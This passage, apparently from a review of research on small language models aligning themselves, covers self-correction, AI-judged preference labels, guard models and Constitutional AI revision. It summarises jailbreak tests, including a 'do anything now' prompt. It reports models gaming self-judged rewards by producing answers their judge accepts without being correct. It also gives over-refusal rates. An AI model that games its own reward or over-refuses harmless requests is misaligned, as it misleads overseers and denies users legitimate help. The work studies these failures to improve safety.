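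| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Question only | 78.6 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Short added phrase about bias | 93.2 | 52.7 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Written reasoning about bias | 98.0 | 71.5 | 84.7 |

Mistral-7B's rise from 36% to 90% is weak evidence of self-correction, because with the same added phrase it also answered "unknown" to 77% of the questions whose answer was in the text, and its average fell. Written reasoning worked better, but the averages rose by only 1 to 5 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo also became evasive, so the problem isn't limited to small models. In Ganguli and colleagues' results, accuracy on questions whose answer was in the text was highest with no request and lowest with the request and written reasoning, although it stayed fairly high throughout.

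Newer models still show the pattern. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that prompts against bias raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2 models on ambiguous questions but sharply lowered it on clear ones. Among larger models, size no longer predicts the result well. In *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026), three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters answered each question, then answered it again after being told to remove bias. One of the two 70-billion-parameter models had the worst bias score of the three.

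Many recent small models also have less to correct. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested three model families on BBQ in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*. Accuracy across ambiguous and clear questions rose from 49% for Qwen3-0.6B to 86% for Qwen3-4B and 89% for Qwen3-8B, without any special effort to reduce bias. SmolLM2 reached only 43% at 1.7 billion parameters, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy increased with size in every family, but bias followed no simple trend.

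### Does the model recognise what it corrects?

A model might correct its answer when asked because it can tell a fair answer from an unfair one, or because it has learned that words like "unbiased" go with answers like "unknown". In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these explanations in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Guangliang Liu had also led the work on Phi-3.

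When asked to correct its answers, with written reasoning, Mistral-7B raised its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions from 59% to 99% for age and from 69% to 98% for disability. The researchers then tested whether the model could recognize bias by asking it which social group in a question was the target of a stereotype. Adding the text of its own self-correction made it worse at this for four of six kinds of bias. In a second test, the model wrote continuations of a text and rewrote them to make them less toxic. Its rewriting reduced toxicity more often than the model could pick the less toxic of two versions from the same sequence. The researchers concluded that these models correct answers without recognizing what makes the new ones better.

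The toxicity test is not decisive. Mistral-7B's average toxicity score was already low, at 0.053, and the request lowered it only to 0.043. Two versions drawn at random from a sequence with so little change may be hard for anyone to tell apart. "Innate" is also an odd standard, since everything a language model can do comes from some kind of training.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025), also led by Liu, argues that self-correction relies on shortcuts in the fine-tuning data, and that these shortcuts make it harder to train a model to both correct and diagnose its answers. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), again from Liu's group, is more favourable. It found that repeated requests activate moral concepts inside the model and make it less uncertain, until its performance settles.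 *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise found that such prompts shift a model's internal representations in interpretable directions. The sceptical and favourable accounts can both be right, because a request may have a real effect inside the model without enabling it to compare two answers.

In self-alignment, a model that corrects by shortcut can still write safe answers to train on, but its developer shouldn't rely on it to choose between answers.

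### RAIN, a search guided by the model's own judgement

In *RAIN*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a method that relies on such judgements and needs no retraining. The model generates several candidates for the next few tokens, then answers a multiple-choice question about whether the text so far is harmful, scored +1 for harmless and −1 for harmful. The method asks the question with the options in both orders and averages the results. The search then returns to its starting point and tries again, favouring continuations that have scored well or that it has rarely explored. When the search ends, the method keeps the continuation it visited most often and moves on to the next few tokens. On larger models, this takes about four times as long as ordinary generation.

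Li and colleagues applied RAIN to pretrained models, using sensitive questions from an Anthropic dataset, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer was harmless. As a simpler comparison, they had each model write 500 answers and pick its own favourite. The last column gives how often the model judged harmfulness correctly, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Model | Harmless, ordinary writing | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN | Accuracy as judge |
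|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

The best-of-500 column comes close to measuring the generation-verification gap for harmlessness. The gap was 0 and 0.5 points for the two models with 7 billion parameters and 5.9 points for the model with 30 billion. RAIN removed 29% of LLaMA-2 7B's harmful answers and 83% of LLaMA 30B's. Starting performance cannot explain this difference, because the two models began at almost the same rate. The most obvious difference between them is that the larger model could recognise harm, while the smaller one barely could.

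The results for RAIN also don't show a threshold at 22 billion parameters. In human ratings, RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from LLaMA-2 13B from 89.5% to 96.6%, which removes about two thirds of the harmful ones, even though the model was only 61% accurate at judging answers. RAIN did not help GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Both were older pretrained models, so a recent chat model of that size might do better.

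### Size, training and dangerous requests

The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested all had the same human-feedback data, so the differences between them can be attributed to size. But the figure of 22 billion parameters is specific to that family and its training. Phi-3 and Mistral-7B responded strongly to similar requests with far fewer parameters. Developers also now often train small models on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that an earlier rule of thumb recommended, as *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) points out.

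It is less certain whether any of this applies to dangerous requests. BBQ offers "unknown" as one of three answer choices, while a model asked for malware has to write its own refusal and keep to it for the whole answer. Refusal may be easier in one respect, because an instruction to refuse is less like a vague request to be fair than like the instruction to answer with "they", which every model from 3.8 billion parameters upwards could follow. Refusing harmless requests is the equivalent of Mistral-7B answering "unknown" to questions it could have answered.

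Li and colleagues also ran RAIN on Vicuna chat models, using harmful requests followed by a string of characters designed to defeat safety training, and the benefit clearly grew with model size. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 72% at 7 billion parameters, from 83% to 38% at 13 billion, and from 94% to 19% at 33 billion.

Among very small models, differences in training can outweigh differences in size. In *SafeTune*, d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026) sent 137 harmful prompts, with no added instruction, to four chat models of about 1 billion parameters. Answers were harmful 46.7% of the time for Qwen3.5 0.8B, 29.2% for Gemma 3 1B, 5.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They then searched for the combination of safety instruction and text-generation settings that made the Qwen model safest. Harmful answers became much rarer on both prompts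 they tried, but the setting that controls repetition mattered most, so the instruction can't account for much of the improvement.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* is the broadest test of simply asking models to be safe, covering 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (0.11). For plain harmful requests, models with more general knowledge gave fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.71), as did models trained on more text (−0.49). The researchers then added safety reminders before and after each request. Most of these requests were jailbreaks. In the model families that were already safer, and in some larger models, the attack success rate fell to between 54% and 86% of its original value. The reminders did little in the less safe families, and in one the rate rose slightly. Some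 models acknowledged the reminder and then gave the harmful answer.

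## Can a small model judge which of two answers is less harmful?

The second stage of Constitutional AI needs a model that can pick the less harmful of two answers. In the RAIN experiments, models with 7 billion parameters could barely recognise harm. Small models did even worse in the most direct test of this comparison, but that test dates from 2023 and small models have improved a good deal since.

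### From a choice to a training signal

The judge in RLAIF chooses between answers A and B, and the researcher turns its probabilities for them, $p_A$ and $p_B$, into a target:

$$t=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

A preference model then learns to give each answer a score $r$ by minimising

$$-t\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-t)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in DPO. This loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=t$. A target of 0.9 therefore pushes the two scores about 2.2 apart, while a target of 0.5 pulls them together. Because reinforcement learning then follows these scores, the chat model also learns any consistent mistake in the judge's choices.

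Bai and colleagues found that these graded targets worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. They think this is because their 52-billion-parameter judge was fairly well calibrated: answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained model gave more extreme answers.

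Even a good judge needs pairs in which one answer is safer than the other. In standard RLAIF, the same model writes both answers to a prompt. If a share $p$ of its answers is safe, a pair contains one safe and one harmful answer with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is at most 50%, and only 18% for a model that is safe 10% or 90% of the time. In the other pairs, the judge has to rank two safe answers or two harmful ones, and its choice may reflect little more than wording.

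*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to ruin someone's reputation. LLaMA-7B wrote two replies that both helped with the plan, then assigned a probability of 0.58 to one being better. About 60% of its labels were less decisive than this one.

### Larger judges did better

Bai and colleagues tested models of different sizes on 438 comparisons, and the larger models were more accurate. Writing out their reasoning helped the larger models considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly more. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human choices.

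They also tested models on 254 whole conversations. Two people had given each conversation either the highest or the lowest possible score for harmfulness, and the model had to judge whether the assistant had behaved harmfully. These should have been easy cases, but small models and models with no worked examples in the prompt did poorly. Yang and colleagues concluded from these results that a judge needed both worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters to do better than guessing. Bai and colleagues point out that the users in these conversations were trying to provoke harmful replies, which may have made the test harder for small models, because a model that reacts to the user's words will call the assistant harmful even when the assistant refused.

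### When the judge is worse than a coin

Yang and colleagues tested RLAIF on pretrained LLaMA models, using just over 40,000 conversations that often contained offensive or unethical requests. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B wrote and labelled the pairs of answers, but they always trained LLaMA-7B. The version with LLaMA-7B's answers and labels is therefore self-alignment, while the version with LLaMA-30B's is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

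To check the labels, the researchers trained a preference model on them and tested it on 2,000 pairs in which people had marked the less harmful answer. The first two rows below are RLAIF, and the last is the researchers' own method:

| How the training pairs were made | Agreement with people, 7B data | Agreement with people, 30B data |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, labelled by the model | 35.6% | 45.7% |
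| Same prompt, labelled by the model with worked examples | 40.6% | 57.0% |
| Opposite prompts, labelled by prompt | 52.4% | 55.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, and on 2,000 pairs chance alone would rarely move that by more than about two points. The preference model scored 35.6%, so it systematically favoured the answer people found more harmful. Reversing all its choices would have raised its accuracy to 64.4%, so the labels did contain information about harm, but a developer with no human labels would not know to reverse them. The wrong preferences were mostly weak, since the model assigned an average probability of 0.492 to the answer people chose.

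Yang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the judging instructions came from Constitutional AI, and several of them list helpfulness as a criterion alongside harmlessness. On a harmful request, the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one. This explanation is plausible because LLaMA-7B's labels for helpfulness produced a preference model that agreed with people 60.6% of the time. It is probably incomplete, though, because RLAIF still did badly with instructions that mentioned only harm. The second is that a small pretrained model asked which answer is "less harmful" may respond to the word "harmful" and pick the harmful one. Human labels can also be wrong, but random errors would move the agreement towards 50%, not below it.

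Labels that agreed with people more often also did not always produce a better model. When LLaMA-30B labeled answers without worked examples, its labels agreed with people less than half the time, yet the model trained on them was reasonably good at avoiding harm. With worked examples, agreement rose to 57.0%, but the final model gave almost the same apology and offer to ask questions whatever the user wrote, even when one user had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues suspect that the worked examples, which were all about harmlessness, outweighed the instructions to be helpful.

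### Labelling by prompt

Their remedy, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), makes the two answers different from the start. It adds a phrase to the prompt just before the model answers, such as "(harmless response)" for one answer and "(harmful response)" for the other. The first answer automatically counts as preferred, so no model has to judge the pair. Refusal steering also writes answers under a changed prompt, but it trains only on the safe answers.

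The two answers to the user who wanted to ruin a reputation were now easy to tell apart. One called the plan a bad idea and warned of serious consequences, and the other encouraged the user to go ahead.

The two prompts should differ in the quality the developer wants and as little as possible in anything else, or the preference model can learn an irrelevant difference. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from their phrases because the trained model soon learned to earn reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

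The preference model's agreement with people rose only to 52.4% with LLaMA-7B's data, barely better than guessing, but the final model improved much more. GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs of replies and judged RLCD's less harmful than RLAIF's in 84.8% of them. Human raters also favored RLCD, with average scores of 5.62 to 3.38 on a scale where 4.5 is a tie. RLAIF lost by almost the same margin when the researchers rounded its graded targets to 0 or 1, so the grading doesn't explain the gap. RLCD's lead shrank with LLaMA-30B's data, where GPT-4 favored it in 60.3% of comparisons and the human ratings averaged 4.71 to 4.29.

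A comparison by Yang and colleagues shows the effect of judging most clearly. They kept the pairs of answers written under opposite prompts but had the model that wrote them relabel them using its own judgement. They then trained LLaMA-7B on each version of the data, with the labels as the main difference. GPT-4 preferred the version trained on prompt-based labels by 86% to 14% when LLaMA-7B had written and relabelled the pairs, but only by 55% to 45% when LLaMA-30B had. This suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model was much better at writing a harmless and a harmful answer on request than at telling them apart afterwards, while the 30-billion-parameter model's judgement was almost as useful as the prompt.

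These results are stronger evidence for contrasting the prompts than for training on pairs of answers. LLaMA-7B was also fine-tuned only on its own answers from the harmless prompt, without reinforcement learning. Human raters found that model about as harmless as the one trained with RLCD (4.49 against 4.51), although GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 69.7% of comparisons. A developer with a weak judge might therefore do nearly as well without comparing answers.

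Creating contrast can also help when the judge is much stronger. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used GPT-3.5 to choose between answers and found that it agreed with people on only 58.6% of pairs across several kinds of task, mostly because it misjudged which answers were correct. To improve safety, they collected harmful answers from the model they were training, had that model rewrite them to be harmless, and paired each answer with its rewrite. They got about 1,000 pairs from 14,000 prompts, since the model already refused many of the requests.

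### Newer small models as judges

LLaMA-7B was a pretrained model from early 2023 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Current chat models of similar size judge harm much better, even in answers to jailbreaks, where the harmful part may be disguised. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,100 answers from 11 model configurations, most of them replies to jailbreaks, and had people score each one for harm. They measured how well different judges agreed with the human scores, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o reached 0.76.

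For small judges, they had one model play several parts. It argues as a critic that the answer is harmful and as a defender that it is not, and then decides as a judge. The table compares this with JailJudge, an earlier method that also combines several judgements:

| Model used as judge | JailJudge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.65 |
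| Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Size still helps within the Qwen3 family, but Qwen3-4B beat the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B. Using debate mattered at least as much as size. Without debate, Qwen3-14B scored only 0.57, below Qwen3-4B with debate. One round raised the 14B model's score to 0.70 and three rounds raised it to 0.73, using more than three times the original computation. Further rounds made it slightly worse. A developer can therefore make the same small model a better judge by using more computation for each verdict. However, these judges marked answers mostly written by other models, and a model may find its own harder to judge.

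Answers from small models can also be harder to judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Llama judge on answers from 16 small models. The judges usually agreed on clearly safe or clearly harmful answers, but agreed much less often on ambiguous ones, some of which were badly written. A weak model may have to judge answers like these during self-alignment.

### Can a tiny model learn to judge?

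Small guard models, which are trained specifically to detect harmful content, can score as well as much larger ones. *HaloGuard 2.0*, by Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), compares open-weight guards on six tests of harmful answers in English. It uses F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the guard flags. A perfect score is 100. Qwen3Guard, from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), scored 81.3 at 0.6 billion parameters and 83.6 at both 4 and 8 billion. The 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard 2.0 also scored 83.6. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.5, and ShieldGemma, with 27 billion, scored 65.6.

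Size also matters little in other comparisons. *RealGuard* (2026) reports scores of about 79 for two guard models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, and about 65 for Llama Guard models with 8 billion and 12 billion. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard model scored 82.7 on harmful answers, second only to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Some of the larger models in that comparison had 23 to 90 times as many parameters as the guard.

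A model with fewer than a billion parameters can learn to recognise harmful answers about as well as one ten times its size, but it needs many training examples. HaloGuard 2.0 trained on 584,575 labelled answers and Qwen3Guard on more than a million examples. A model starting self-alignment has not had this training.

A guard model can also score well but fail at the comparison that RLAIF needs. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on 332 pairs, each made of a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer. Its verdicts depended mostly on the prompt, yet its average F1 was 72.8. The cause was its training data, in which 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without reading further.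 This test is somewhat stricter than a choice between A and B, because a guard that flags both answers may still give the harmful one a higher score.

Lenin and colleagues fixed much of the problem by training on 106,043 more answers, with each safe answer matched to a harmful one for the same prompt, and then averaging the new guard's parameters with the old one's. In an earlier attempt, different models had written the safe and harmful answers. That guard's accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88%, but its average F1 rose by only 0.16 points, probably in part because it had learned to recognise the models' writing styles. RLCD reduces this risk by using one model to write both answers from similar prompts.

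Much less training may be enough to bring out some judging ability. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) found that pretrained models could already predict, to a substantial degree, the scores an outside judge would give their answers. About 160 training examples made the predictions noticeably better, and the result also held for Llama-3-8B. However, the scores measured general qualities of the answers, not harmlessness, and the training examples relied on the outside judge. Adding worked examples to the prompt had not made LLaMA-7B's harmlessness labels useful.

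### Training a model on its own verdicts

*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that small chat models can now judge well enough for self-alignment. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, using each model's own judgments as the reward. Each model judged whether the request was harmful, whether its answer was harmful, and whether the answer suited the request.

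An answer earned 1 point if the model classified the request as harmful and the answer as safe, and lost 1 point if it classified both as harmful. If it classified the request as safe, a safe answer earned half a point and a harmful one lost half a point. When the model judged a safe answer unsuitable for the request, the reward changed sign, so an answer that refused a harmless question lost half a point. The model wrote eight answers to every request, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The model therefore never had to compare two answers directly. If all eight received the same reward, it learned nothing from that request.

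The training requests included ordinary ones as well as harmful ones, many disguised by four jailbreak methods. A GPT model, not the trained model, decided whether attacks had succeeded. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on safe answers from Anthropic's much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts:

| Model | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, MaliciousInstruct | Over-refusal |
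|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 34% | 28% | 6% |
| Trained on Claude's answers | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| Trained on its own verdicts | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 81% | 51% | 2% |
| Trained on Claude's answers | 6% | 6% | 17% |
| Trained on its own verdicts | 0% | 3% | 6% |

The AdvBench figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the training requests came from the same collection and used the same jailbreaks. MaliciousInstruct is a better test because its harmful requests are new and two of its four jailbreak methods did not appear in training. Against those two methods, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 32% to 4% and from 20% to 0%. Both models refused slightly more harmless requests than before, but fewer than the versions trained on Claude's answers. Their scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most three points.

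This looks like the reverse of the RLCD result. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B recognised the request as harmful but still answered it harmfully in 62% of the AdvBench tests, while it made the opposite mistake in only 6%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the same problem, recognising every harmful request in a related test but resisting only 21% of them. But the experiments measured different abilities. LLaMA-7B was explicitly instructed to write harmlessly, whereas Qwen2.5-7B faced jailbreaks designed to override its safety training. Deciding whether a request is harmful is also easier than ranking two answers to it. Ding and colleagues also started from chat models, so newer pretraining alone cannot explain their success.

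A model trained on its own verdicts may learn to produce wrong answers that its judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models to solve school mathematics problems without written reasoning, rewarding answers that the model itself judged acceptable. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Even when an answer had to pass three judges from other model families, 55% of the wrong answers got through. Zhou also shows that the difference between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the risk is greatest when a model is rarely right.

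Safety training may be less exposed, because most chat models can already write a refusal. The outside judge's results also suggest that Ding and colleagues' models became safer. The rising reward alone could not have shown this, because it could also rise if the model learned to rate harmful answers as safe.

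## What happens when models of 7 to 9 billion parameters critique and revise themselves?

Revising an answer is easier for a model than choosing between two, because the revision only has to be safer than the draft. The critique-and-revision stage of Constitutional AI should therefore suit small models better than the stage in which a model compares answers. In most experiments with models of this size, the answers became safer. But one of the trained models began to repeat itself endlessly, and later work cites that failure as a reason to doubt that small models can improve themselves.

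### Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B

Zhang first fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The resulting chat model, which served as the baseline, often answered harmful requests.

This model then critiqued and revised its own answers to harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset. One user asked which bank robbers had been most effective and got away with it. The draft listed famous robbers, beginning with John Dillinger. When the model critiqued the draft, it found nothing offensive in the list but noted that the question seemed to glorify crime. It still wrote a more cautious revision, which stressed how serious robbery is.

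Zhang collected about 11,000 of these conversations and fine-tuned the model on the revisions from 10,000 of them. The fine-tuned model answered harmful questions twice each, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. This produced about 6,000 pairs, of which Zhang dropped the 3% where GPT-4o made no clear choice and used roughly 5,000 for DPO. HeX-PHI, in the table below, is a set of harmful requests:

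| Measure | Baseline | After Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HeX-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

More than four fifths of the lost helpfulness came from the second turn. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning data paired each question with a single answer, so it included no follow-up questions. Another is that when the first answer ends in a loop, the second question comes after pages of repetition.

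Zhang tested only the baseline and the final model. The 29-point fall in attack success could therefore come mostly from the model's own revisions or mostly from GPT-4o's choices. Zhang didn't measure over-refusal either.

### Where the repetition came from

Some of the final model's answers ended in a loop, repeating an offer of further help, a wish for a great day and a smiley. Zhang doesn't say how often this happened.

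Zhang traced the loop to the revisions, many of which contained rows of repeated emojis. The model learned to repeat emojis, and according to Zhang, this led it to repeat whole sentences. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang based it on inspecting the data and did not test it by retraining the model without the emojis.

Zhang also drew the broader conclusion that self-improvement must be "emergent", meaning that it appears only in large enough models, because the 8-billion-parameter model could not tell noise from content while Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model could. However, Zhang did not test a larger model in the same setup, and Bai and colleagues trained the Anthropic model differently. They used far more prompts, revised each answer four times, mixed in ordinary helpful answers and used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The helpful answers may be the most important difference,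 since they would have given the model many examples of replies that end normally.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless cites Zhang's result for the general claim that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse.

Larger models can fail in the same way. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that produce nonsense or repeat one string after fine-tuning on their own output, and shows this happening in Qwen3 14B. The researchers excluded from their results every model with more than 5% degenerate answers. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), models from four families trained on their own programs for five rounds, and all scored lower at the end than at the start. How fast they declined did not depend on initial capability alone. Having the models review their own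 code before training changed the size of the decline but did not prevent it.

"Model collapse" usually refers to a training loop in which, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the data drift further from human text with every round and performance on rare cases suffers early. Zhang's model went through only one round of fine-tuning and one of DPO, so it is more accurate to say that it copied a flaw in its training data, and a developer can remove such a flaw.

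Filtering can help even over many rounds of self-training. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each on its own output. They tracked compositionality, or how systematically a language builds complex meanings from simpler parts. It rose at first and then fell, unless the researchers kept only text that worked for a task. Discarding text at random did not help.

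### Cleaning the training data

In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* (2026), Zhang used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to clean the revisions, as Zhang had suggested in the first study. GPT-4o-mini cut repeated sentences down to one, removed emojis and stray foreign characters, and deleted endings that broke off mid-sentence. Zhang instructed it to add nothing and to keep every refusal exactly as strong as before. Without these instructions, GPT-4o-mini could have made the answers safer itself.

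GPT-4o-mini cleaned about 22,000 responses in two passes. It cleaned the revisions before fine-tuning, then the fine-tuned model's pairs of answers before GPT-4o judged them. Zhang added the second pass because the fine-tuned model might still repeat itself, and DPO could then reinforce the repetition. The cleaned data included 9,844 training pairs, nearly twice as many as in the first study.

Both training stages ran smoothly. In DPO, the quantity $\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]$, which measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer, grew from 0.020 to 0.377. The final value implies a probability of 0.59 that the preferred answer is better. By the end, the model ranked 67.6% of pairs correctly. Its entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, fell only from 1.199 to 1.136, whereas it would be near zero in a model stuck in a loop.

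Zhang describes the run as free of collapse, but training curves can't establish that, because they show how the model scores answers it is given, and looping appears when the model writes its own. Zhang also notes that the curves match the healthy part of the first study's curves, but the model in that study still looped. Zhang did not run the training again on uncleaned data for comparison.

The missing evidence is a test of the finished model. Zhang has prepared one but not yet run it, so the attack success rate, helpfulness and amount of repetition are all unknown. One of the planned measures of repetition is

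$$\text{rep-}n=1-\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-word sequences}}.$$

The text "have a great day have a great day" contains seven two-word sequences, only four of them different, so its rep-2 is 43%.

Zhang planned to compare four versions of the data: uncleaned, cleaned by simple rules, cleaned by a model, and cleaned by both. Only the model-cleaned version has been used for training. The rule-cleaned version would be especially informative, because deleting repeated emojis should not require GPT-4o-mini. If simple rules were enough, a small model would not depend on a stronger one for this step. *No Model Required* (2026) also suggests that a stronger model may not be necessary. It tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through six generations of training on its own text and found that a statistic computed from the text alone could detect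 the growing repetition.

### Similar training on Mistral 7B

More than a year before Zhang's first study, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) reported a more successful attempt with a model of similar size. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used the Mistral 7B chat model to write drafts, critiques and revisions for about 42,600 prompts from the Anthropic dataset that Zhang also used. These revisions had flaws too, such as opening with "sure, here is a revised response", but the team made such flaws less common by putting worked examples in the prompt.

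The team then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Mistral 7B on revisions mixed with a large set of helpful conversations. For DPO, they used each revision as the preferred answer and its draft as the rejected one, so no model had to judge the pairs.

On ten harmful prompts left out of training, the resulting model avoided harmful content all ten times, compared with five times for a model trained without the revisions. When a jailbreak told the models that they could "do anything now", the first avoided harmful content five times and the second once. Adding DPO after fine-tuning did not change these counts. Helpfulness rose slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38 on MT-Bench, when Hugging Face added 15% of the revision data. Hugging Face reported no collapse and thinks the trained model inherited some of this helpfulness from the chat model that wrote the revisions.

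The test used only ten prompts, and the model trained on the revisions was not exactly the same as the one that wrote them. But both had 7 billion parameters, so a model of that size can write revisions clean enough to train on. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models collapse because they are small.

*Contextual Constitutional AI*, a course project, came closer to self-alignment by training a later Mistral 7B chat model on its own revisions. On the same ten prompts, safe answers rose from six to ten without the jailbreak and from two to ten with it. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.62 to 6.01, about the same relative loss as Zhang found. The project used only 800 helpful examples alongside 3,000 harmful prompts at each stage, a much smaller share of helpful examples than Hugging Face used. It also started from a finished chat model, which had more helpfulness to lose.

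The project is most useful for an example in which the critique failed because the principle didn't fit the request. A user asked how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, and the draft explained how. The randomly chosen principle was about misogyny. The model correctly found no real sign of it, then wrote a revision that was meant to be free of gender bias but still explained how to steal the phone. Training on that revision would teach the model to help with theft.

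As a remedy, the author had the model identify what was wrong with each draft and chose a principle to match. The model found no fault in about 60% of the drafts. When the author discarded those, the trained model resisted the jailbreak on only four of ten prompts. When the author kept them and assigned them random principles, it resisted on all ten and scored 6.15 on MT-Bench. Apparently, the better-matched principles did not make up for losing more than half of a small dataset.

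### Why some critiques fail

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs*, studied critique and revision without any training. They used four chat models whose refusals had been removed, so that safer answers could not come just from the models' existing tendency to refuse. Each model answered 90 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories. It was then prompted to check its answer for anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and to rewrite it. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to refuse politely if the request itself was harmful.

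The two models built on Llama improved most. One of them, R1-Llama, is a Llama 3.1-8B model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 to reason in writing before it answers. It stopped giving harmful answers altogether in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less. The table sets these results beside two multiple-choice tests, MMLU for general knowledge and the part of SafetyBench about illegal activities, both taken after the refusals had been removed:

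| Model | MMLU | SafetyBench, illegal activities | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | 55.7% | 77.4% | Largest |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68.1% | 83.8% | Large |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 82.1% | Limited |
| Gemma-2 9B | 71.2% | 81.3% | Limited |

General knowledge did not predict the gain. R1-Llama scored lowest on general knowledge and on recognising illegal activities, yet it reduced harm the most. Chacón Menke and Tan suggest that its written reasoning helped. That is plausible, since the other Llama model is based on the same pretrained model, but the two differ in all their later training, not only in whether they write out their reasoning.

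Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 mostly failed because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques suggested improvements that could make a harmful answer more dangerous. Llama-3.1 often identified the problem but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content. R1-Llama made both kinds of mistake.

These failures would have different effects in training. If the critique misses the harm, the developer trains the model on another harmful answer. A better critique prompt could reduce this problem. If the revision only adds warnings, the model learns to give harmful help with a disclaimer, which a stricter instruction to refuse could make less likely.

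The differences between model families may partly be a side effect of removing refusals. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen2.5 fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while the two Llama models lost less than a percentage point. The altered Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, but could still classify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. Its weak critiques may therefore be poor evidence of how well an ordinary Qwen2.5 would critique its own answers. Gemma-2 was also given slightly different prompts because it does not support a system prompt.

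### Critique with refusals left in place

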